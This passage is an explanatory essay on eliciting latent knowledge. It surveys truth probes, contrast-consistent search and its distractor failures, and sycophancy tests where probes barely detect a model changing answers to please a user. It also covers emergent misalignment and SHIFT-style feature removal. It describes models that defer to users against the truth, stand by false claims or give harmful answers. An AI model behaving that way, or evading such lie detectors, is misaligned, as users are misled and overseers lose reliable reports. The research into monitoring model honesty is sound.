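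The detector may be responding partly to the name itself. On the datasets about capital cities and authors, the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so their answers differed little, yet the detector still scored between about 0.7 and 0.9. Testing it on prompts with a third name and correct answers would show how often it raises false alarms. A detector for real use would also need a threshold, and one based on easy questions might flag honest answers to hard ones.

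### A probe that found bananas

All of Mallen and colleagues' best probes needed some correct labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to do almost entirely without them. It takes each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "no" (x⁻), and looks for a probe p that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

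The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one, as they should if p measures belief. The second keeps the probe from always answering 50%. People need to label examples only to find out which end of the scale means "true".

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this condition is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could output 1 for p(x⁺) and 0 for p(x⁻) when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two values always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. A perfect score therefore shows only that the probe found some property that splits the questions in two, which may not be what the model knows.

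A linear probe can't necessarily read every such property from the activations, so they also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS had worked well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

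An opinion is a more realistic distraction than random words, which are easy to spot. When each prompt included a sentence about whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, though they still did fairly well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

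Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may not have detected Alice's opinion. In the film experiment, a probe that checked whether the same word appeared twice ("Alice thinks it is positive", "I think it is positive") would have given the same results. This is a reasonable caution about the mechanism, but the probe failed to detect the sentiment under either explanation.

Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave consistently like truth, so people could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, which would be a problem for future methods too. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent, so adding more consistency conditions wouldn't rule them out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing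 of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster, which removes prominent features like the added words. A simulated person's beliefs could remain, though, if the clusters don't differ in those beliefs.

Results from the quirky models are further evidence against relying on CCS. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. Its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled questions. However, CCS probes rarely learned to repeat the model's output, and their performance on familiar questions was a good predictor of their performance on Bob's.

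### Truth, or what people accept?

More recent work has mostly used probes trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. These probes often work on new topics, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether they rely on wording by training a second classifier on the words alone. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word classifier got 49% of statements about Spanish translations right, no better than guessing, while published probes on two language models got 97%. So these probes use something other than wording. But when the training statements all said "larger than" and the test statements said "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right, apparently because it had learned something like "the first number is larger". The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%.

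*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also finds that the direction separating true from false changes with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt.

None of this separates truth from accepted belief, because people labelled the statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes probably capture the overlap between objective facts and what most people accept. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way this could happen. True statements tend to appear near each other in text, as do false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it distinguishes the two kinds of text. They reproduced this in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate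 true from false. If truth directions arise this way in large models, those models could represent careful writers' shared errors as true.

We can test this with historical beliefs, because people once accepted claims now known to be false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin. They then applied truth probes to claims the person would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also trained a model on narrow harmful examples until it gave harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For that model, the first column below gives the change for false claims about historical atrocities.

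| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by false claims when challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| More thorough character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The probe's reading hardly changed when the model answered in character, so the probe doesn't simply follow the model's output. But the last two models stood by false claims about equally often, although one model's probe score had risen more than twice as much as the other's. The probe score and this behaviour evidently reflect different things.

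The scores before training may be more relevant here. After the model was trained to answer in character, false claims that people of the time believed scored 0.43, and claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. That training added only 0.05, so the false claims seem to have already scored well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe's score may partly reflect how widely a claim is accepted, or the model may be less certain about obscure claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief.

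A model that tells users what they want to hear comes closer to the human simulator. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They looked for cases where the model changed its answer to agree. Probes trained on one kind of statement (facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other kinds, but on these changed answers their AUC-ROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the changes may not be lies, since a model could reasonably defer to a user with a doctorate in the subject. Still, the probes gave almost no warning in a situation where the answer a user approves of can differ from the true one.

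In another test, Ying and colleagues ask the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects false statements, so they count true ones as lies. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score near 0 on these labels, and one that tracked what the user expects would score near 1. The factual probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction, but the labels in the dishonesty test are reversed, so this probe can't be tracking literal truth alone.

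Several studies suggest that probes detect the model's own opinion. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) finds that probe readings predict whether a model will retract an answer, but don't always match whether the answer is correct. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the readings of a probe fitted to a model's first answers later tracked whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. Detecting the model's opinion is the goal of ELK, as long as the opinion is the predictor's and not that of a person it imitates.

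The available tests rarely include cases where the right answer and the proxy differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, defines a model's belief as what it consistently answers when it has no reason to lie, and discards every question where that belief disagrees with the accepted answer. This makes sense for studying lies, but it also removes any question on which the model might know better than the people who wrote the answers.

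### Two classifiers with identical answers

In the vault example, the right and wrong reporters give the same answers in training, and people can't label the cases where they differ. Researchers have isolated the first difficulty as the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers give the same output on every input from some ambiguous set, but only one performs the intended task. Researchers must find out which one, without any labelled inputs on which the two disagree. In the hard version, they have no such inputs at all, while in the relaxed version they have some without labels. In both versions, they can use anything inside the classifiers.

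In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple case of this problem. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using short biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors were male and all the nurses were female, so the classifier could label every biography correctly from gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

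Their method, SHIFT, requires units that people can interpret. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to recognisable things, such as female names. SHIFT then has four steps:

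1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies, and keep the most important. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and most of these had to do with gender.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with the features still at zero.

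| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After step 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After step 4 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced, labelled data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score 50% in the second column. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. SHIFT thus nearly matched a classifier trained with labels that resolve the ambiguity, without using such labels in its own training.

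Removing individual neurons didn't work nearly as well. People couldn't interpret them, and even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which 55 to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

Other papers have repeated the approach with variations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on three language models with less computation and fewer features, though a person still picks out the features about gender. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several autoencoders and removes the 20 features most related to gender. One way of combining the autoencoders did worse than the baselines, possibly because it produced more than 20 similar gender features, so the classifier could still use those that remained.

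Once someone has identified the unwanted directions in a language model, concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) removes them from the activations at every step of fine-tuning, so the model can't learn to rely on them. In the paper's experiment on emergent misalignment, this reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task.

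### What a person still has to judge

Both methods replace labels for the disagreement set with a person's judgement about features. This is easy for gender and profession, because anyone can see that a feature for female names shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse. The person has to know what the task is about, but not which shortcut the classifier learned.

Even here, the judgement relied on information from outside the ambiguous biographies, because Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using a large collection of ordinary text, which includes female professors and male nurses. This could be seen as bringing in examples from the disagreement set by another route. However, the ambiguous biographies alone would also show that a feature activates on female pronouns. They couldn't rule out that it activates only when the pronoun refers to a nurse, though that would be an odd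 thing for a feature to represent. Such alternatives might seem less odd with larger models and subtler concepts.

The judgement would be much harder in the vault. Suppose a reporter depends on a feature that activates on true statements. The feature could represent "true" or "what well-informed people consider true". A person who reads the texts that activate it can only check statements that people are able to judge, and both interpretations fit those statements equally well. Deciding which one the feature represents is then as hard as choosing between the reporters.

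Researchers could interpret a feature by what the network computes it from and what it affects, as well as by the texts that activate it. A feature for what people believe might depend on other features about who is watching or how much they understand. Researchers could also start with cases where a shortcut is easier to recognise. If a reporter's answer about the diamond always depends on features about the camera, that is a warning sign even to someone who can't tell whether the diamond is there. But an honest reporter might also use the camera as evidence, so the person would have to work out how the reporter uses those features.

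People can also judge only the features the method shows them. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoders left 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a reporter could rely on a simulation of human belief that is partly in that unexplained portion.
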